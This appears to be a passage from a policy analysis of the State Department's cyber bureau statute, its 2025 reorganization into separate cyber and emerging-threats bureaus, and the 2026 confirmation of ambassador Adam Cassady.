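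Section 9503 sets much firmer requirements. Under the U.S. Code, the president, acting through the secretary of state, had to produce an international cyberspace and digital policy strategy within a year, by 23 December 2023. The strategy must be public, though it may have a classified annex. It must include nine elements, such as a description of new threats, an assessment of whether existing tools have deterred attackers, and a review of whether the department is "properly organized" for the work. The secretary must then brief six congressional committees within 30 days. S. 4653 had required a briefing for only the two foreign affairs committees, and the final text added the armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers.

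The strategy must also be updated within 90 days of any material change in the policy it describes, and within a year of each new president's inauguration. For the administration that took office on 20 January 2025, the one-year deadline fell in January 2026. These deadlines give Congress something definite to check, whereas the reporting-line clause does so only when a secretary uses it.

Section 9506 requires the secretary to create positions for recruiting and keeping people with backgrounds in technical fields, including cybersecurity, data science and artificial intelligence. These recruiters work in the department's personnel bureau, and Congress authorized $750,000 a year for them through 2027. Another section requires a course on new technologies for senior officials. In the first year, 20 percent of them should pass, and another 10 percent each year after that, which would meet the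 80 percent target in the seventh year.

Section 9508 creates a Regional Technology Officer Program, which assigns diplomats to work on technology in particular parts of the world. Congress asked the department to plan for at least 15 of these officers and authorized up to $25 million a year for fiscal years 2023 through 2027, the largest sum in the title, though the money itself has to come from appropriations acts. The 2022 text did not assign the program to any bureau. According to the U.S. Code, Congress assigned the program to the cyber bureau in December 2024, in an amendment that uses the name "Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy".

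### Leftover references

The law contains another mistake. When the drafters moved the Senate text into the defense bill, they changed most of the section numbers but left two references to "title V" of the State Department act in the list of duties. The enacted act has no title V, since its titles start at XCI. The mistake remained in a version of the U.S. Code current through Public Law 119-73, with an editorial note that the phrase "probably means title XCV".

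Another duty refers to the "cyber strategy in section 9501", but that section contains the policy, and the strategy is in section 9503. Neither error is likely to matter, because the intended meaning is clear, but they suggest that nobody read this part of the bill very closely in its last weeks.

### Four texts compared

Between 2018 and 2022, the drafters moved oversight of cyber diplomacy up from an under secretary to the deputy secretary, but they also made the reporting line easier to change. Each text in the table allows that change sooner than the one before it.

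| | House text, 2018 | Senate committee text, 2018 | H.R. 1251, 2021 | Statute, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Office of Cyber Issues | Office of Cyberspace and the Digital Economy | Bureau of International Cyberspace Policy | Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy |
| Head | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed |
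| Reporting line | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher, for four years | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher, for one year | Deputy secretary, unless the secretary changes it |
| Moving it to another under secretary | Needs a new law | Allowed after four years | Allowed after one year, with consultation, "data and evidence" and a plan 15 days before | Allowed at any time, with consultation, a justification and a plan 15 days before |

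## The statute in use and the division of the bureau, 2023 to 2026

For about two and a half years after Congress passed the statute, the head of the cyber bureau reported to the deputy secretary of state, as the law provides by default. The bureau's first ambassador-at-large was Nathaniel Fick, a retired Marine Corps officer and technology executive. According to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026), Fick took a firm line with Chinese officials over intrusions into American critical infrastructure. He stepped down in January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term.

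In 2024, after missing the deadline of 23 December 2023, the department published the international strategy that Congress had required. Its theme was "digital solidarity", which Cybersecurity Dive summarized as protecting American networks through collective international security and resilience. In practice, much of this consisted of foreign aid.

### Costa Rica, the assistance fund and GAO's findings

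The usual example is Costa Rica, where a criminal group linked to Russia disrupted public services in 2022 with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The bureau and other agencies helped the government recover and strengthen its defenses. At a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2025, printed as *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), Latesha Love-Grayer, a director at the GAO, said that the resulting changes in Costa Rica's policies gave Intel enough security to invest $1.2 billion, which it probably would not have done otherwise. Theodore Nemeroff, who had worked on cyber issues at the National Security Council, added that the aid led to closer cooperation on telecommunications. Intel's reasons are hard to check from outside, but the case supports the broad design better than most of the 2019 arguments did, because security aid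 led directly to commercial and telecommunications work.

Congress also gave the bureau a dedicated cyber assistance fund, because help had been taking too long to reach countries under attack. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the subcommittee that the bureau could now get experts to a partner country in as little as two days. The experts come from private companies. The bureau also worked with the Defense Department, whose teams search partner countries' networks for weaknesses. Bureau staff then arranged help to fix the weaknesses they found.

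GAO reported in 2024 that the bureau still had trouble clarifying its role, hiring staff and finding the right expertise. The bureau had 11 agreements with other agencies, including Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, and Love-Grayer thought these worked well because they settled who would lead. Leadership was less clear inside the State Department, where the human rights and law enforcement bureaus also worked on cyber issues. The three bureaus met regularly but still had difficulty deciding who should lead some initiatives.

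The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Keith Self of Texas, gave an example of this. The department had agreed to a United Nations cybercrime treaty against the cyber bureau's recommendations, which Self said raised doubts about how much authority the bureau really had. At the time, the bureau had both a Senate-confirmed head and a direct line to the deputy secretary.

The bureau told GAO that it had trained about 250 diplomats in cyber issues. Hiring was harder because the bureau needed people with both technical and diplomatic skills. Nemeroff said private employers paid such people hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the State Department had no special pay for cyber staff. But the 2022 statute allowed up to 25 hires outside the ordinary pay rules, so the department had apparently made little or no use of this authority.

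### Rubio's division of the bureau

The week before the hearing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to reorganize the department, which would split the cyber bureau between the department's economic and security sides. On 11 July 2025 the department dismissed between nine and 11 of the bureau's staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which relied largely on anonymous sources. Those dismissed included five of the eight people who handled relations with particular countries and regions. Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for cyberspace security, also received notice, though she could appeal. The department reassigned Jennifer Bachus, who was again the bureau's acting head.

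| Unit before July 2025 | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | New Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Digital Freedom | Effectively closed; many staff moved to the under secretary for public diplomacy |
| Strategy, Programs, and Communications | Aid managers stayed in the cyber bureau; strategy and communications staff moved to the economic under secretary's office |

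The department also moved what was left of the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, the placement Tillerson had proposed in February 2018.

The new arrangement seems even closer to Pompeo's plan for a security bureau, which would have divided the work the same way. But Pompeo would have put an ambassador-at-large in charge of that bureau. Under the 2022 statute, the ambassador heads the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which has now lost its main security unit. The Senate therefore confirms the official in charge of telecommunications and digital policy, while a career diplomat runs the bureau that handles cyberattacks.

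### Reasons for and against the split

A department spokesperson defended the reorganization in general terms, telling Cybersecurity Dive that it would make the department "more accountable, more accessible, and more transparent". The spokesperson said many of the offices the department was eliminating had outlived their purpose, strayed from it or duplicated other work.

GAO's findings gave some support to the complaint about duplication. Closing the Digital Freedom unit removed one overlap with the human rights bureau, although many of the unit's staff went to public diplomacy instead of that bureau. Duplication seems a weaker explanation for moving the cyberspace security unit, because GAO's examples of overlap involved human rights and law enforcement.

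Christopher Ford's 2020 argument that cybersecurity belongs with arms control is a better case for that move. In Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly said the placement treats cyber, AI and space as part of the same strategic discussion as conventional and nuclear weapons. He called this "the right instinct" but doubted that diplomats could move fast enough.

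Chris Painter, the former cyber coordinator, called the split "short-sighted and illogical" and predicted turf wars, much as he had in 2019. He said other governments and companies had valued having a single place to go at the State Department. Painter had run the office, so his view is not neutral, but the bureau's rapid aid for countries under attack illustrates his concern. The people who manage the aid now work under the economic under secretary, while the specialists in responding to cyberattacks work under the under secretary for arms control. One of Cybersecurity Dive's sources said it was unclear whether the program would remain effective.

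At the April hearing, Self asked the three witnesses what Congress should require when it reauthorized the bureau. Fixler said that keeping the bureau's economic and security work together mattered more than where it was placed in the department. Nemeroff agreed and thought no placement was perfect, but wanted any under secretary in charge of the bureau to care about its whole mission. Love-Grayer also wanted the work kept together but gave more weight to the reporting line. GAO had found that reporting to the deputy secretary gave the ambassador more influence and made it easier to win support for major decisions.

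The witnesses agreed most strongly on keeping the units together, which the drafters of the 2022 statute had left to the secretary.

### Consultation and the required report

The statute allowed Rubio to put the bureau under the economic under secretary once he had consulted the two foreign affairs committees and sent them the required report. William Keating of Massachusetts, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that Rubio had announced the plan "without any meaningful consultation with Congress". Keating's statement does not show that Rubio broke the law, because the department had not yet moved the bureau and Rubio still had about two months to comply. Self already expected the move and told the witnesses that the bureau was "probably not going to stay under the deputy secretary".

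It is unclear whether Rubio sent the report before July. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the changes does not mention one. Neither do the written questions about the split that Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent to the nominee for ambassador in April 2026. These omissions are weak evidence that he did not send it, because the department may have included the justification in a general notice about the whole reorganization. Such a notice could meet the requirement if it also covered the plan and the consultations that the clause calls for.

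The committees should at least know whether they received a report under the clause. A complaint about moving the cyberspace security unit is harder to base on the clause, which does not cover transfers of staff. Shaheen relied instead on the statute's list of duties. She quoted the provisions that make the ambassador the department's principal cyber official and the secretary's representative in government efforts to "deter and counter cyber adversaries". She contrasted these duties with the loss of much of the old bureau's talent to the new one.

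### The November 2025 delegation

On 25 November 2025 the department published a delegation of authority, which lets an official exercise the secretary's powers. PRIA's *Delegation of Authority; Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025), a summary of the notice, describes Rubio as giving the ambassador important powers, including approving submarine cables, securing technology supply chains and protecting Americans' data from foreign threats.

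Most of this was already in place. The State Department's *Delegation of Authority Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2023) shows that Blinken delegated the powers over cables and supply chains in May 2023, along with a role in advising the committee that reviews foreign participation in American telecommunications. The main addition seems to be the protection of data.

The delegation took effect immediately, although there was no ambassador to use it. It suggests that Rubio meant the post to survive with some real authority, mostly over the telecommunications and technology work that had stayed in the bureau. But it would not satisfy the reporting-line clause, because delegating powers to an official does not explain to Congress why that official should report to someone else.

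### The strategy update

The statute also required the new administration to update the international strategy by 20 January 2026. It is unclear whether it did. At the nominee's hearing in April, James Risch, now the committee's chairman, listed several administration policies that the ambassador would advance, but did not include an updated international strategy (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Nominations*, 2026). The nominee did not mention one in his opening statement or written answers either, though he cited the president's memorandum on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

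By March 2026 the administration had issued a national cybersecurity strategy with six pillars, according to Computer Weekly. A national strategy would not necessarily meet the State Department's obligation, because the international strategy must also include a review of how the department is organized. That review would have been an obvious place to defend splitting the bureau.

### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

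The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, about eight months after it began breaking up the cyber bureau. hi-tech.ua's *Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported that Congress received formal notice on 20 March. Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the new bureau and reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security.

The Bureau of Emerging Threats has five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reported that the bureau would concentrate on adversaries that use technology for espionage or military advantage, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its remit includes AI and quantum computing. At the launch, the department gave no details of the bureau's budget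 or staff, or of how it would work with other agencies that deal with cybersecurity.

The new bureau's name also drew some criticism. The previous summer, a person familiar with the reorganization had told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity "is not 'emerging'", because the threat already exists, and wondered whether the planners understood the subject. The bureau's legal position matters more than its name. Congress wrote the cyber bureau and its ambassador into law, but the department set up the new bureau itself, as Blinken had done with the cyber bureau in 2022.

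### Legislation after the split

Congress had a chance to respond in September 2025, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a group of State Department bills. Risch and Shaheen produced a Senate text, and the defense act for fiscal year 2026 then included a division of State Department provisions. Congress apparently left the 2022 reporting-line clause unchanged, since a version of the U.S. Code updated after that act still contains it. If so, reporting to the deputy secretary remains the default, and a later secretary could restore it without a new law.

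Some members have tried to add to the ambassador's work on telecommunications, the area where the post had lost the least. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, sponsored H.R. 8320, the USA 6G Global Leadership Act, with support from both parties. According to Legis1, the bill would give the ambassador a central role in preparing for two conferences of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, in 2026 and 2027. The ambassador would also brief Congress every quarter and develop a strategy to counter Chinese and Russian influence over 6G standards. The House referred the bill to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 16 April 2026.

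The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would be the obvious place for any larger measure. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved S. 4784 the next day, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that in July Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill from advancing because of the administration's handling of the war with Iran. A delay to the bill also delays any State Department provisions it might carry, even though the dispute did not concern the department.

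### Adam Cassady's confirmation

Trump nominated Adam Cassady as ambassador. Cassady was deputy head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and had also worked at the Federal Communications Commission, so his experience suited the work that remained in the bureau. NTIA welcomed the nomination on 2 March 2026 in its *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on the Nomination of Adam Cassady* (2026). By then the post had been vacant for more than a year.

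The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard Cassady on 16 April, with four other nominees. Risch, who had introduced the Senate's version of the statute with Menendez in 2022, described the reorganization as an expansion because the bureau had gained a wider science and technology mission. In a written question, he asked how Cassady would combine this mission with the bureau's "original statutory cyber functions". Cassady replied that bringing science and technology policy into the bureau had increased collaboration and reduced overlap. He did not explain how the bureau would carry out its cyber functions after losing the security unit.

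Shaheen asked Cassady in writing to ensure that the bureau's mission would follow its congressional mandate. He agreed in one sentence that did not mention the split. Senators can hold him to that promise, but he cannot keep it alone, because the cyberspace security staff work for Vu and DiNanno, and only officials above them both can direct the two bureaus to work together.

The Senate confirmed Cassady on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a package of more than 70 nominees (Matishak, 2026, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*). Since senators voted on the whole package, the close result is weak evidence of their views of Cassady or the bureau. Matishak wrote that Cassady had faced little scrutiny at his hearing and that it was unclear how much influence he would have. Nextgov also reported that the limits of his job were not entirely clear.

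### Who handles AI diplomacy

Before the reorganization, a separate office under a special envoy for critical and emerging technology coordinated American diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. In July 2025 the department dismissed all five of the office's civil servants, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though some Foreign Service officers remained for the time being. Cassady told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the reorganization had given the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy the lead on these technologies.

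The cyber bureau therefore promotes American AI abroad and opposes foreign rules that the administration considers too restrictive. Risch expected Cassady to play a major part in carrying out the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. When Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania asked about the European Union's AI Act, Cassady promised to press the EU to avoid excessive regulation that harms American companies. He also intended to encourage other governments to adopt the American approach.

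The Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with the misuse of AI by hostile governments and terrorist groups, and its Office of Disruptive Technology probably handles much of that work.

Some questions belong to both bureaus. Shaheen asked Cassady whether the United States should sell advanced Nvidia chips to China, which could use them to build up its own AI industry. Cassady said that the administration was balancing prosperity against national security and that he did not yet have a strong view. The Commerce Department runs export controls, but the State Department still needs a position on a matter that is both commercial and military. Cassady and Vu report to different under secretaries, so a disagreement between them on such a case may have to go up to the deputy secretary, to whom the head of the cyber bureau used to report directly.
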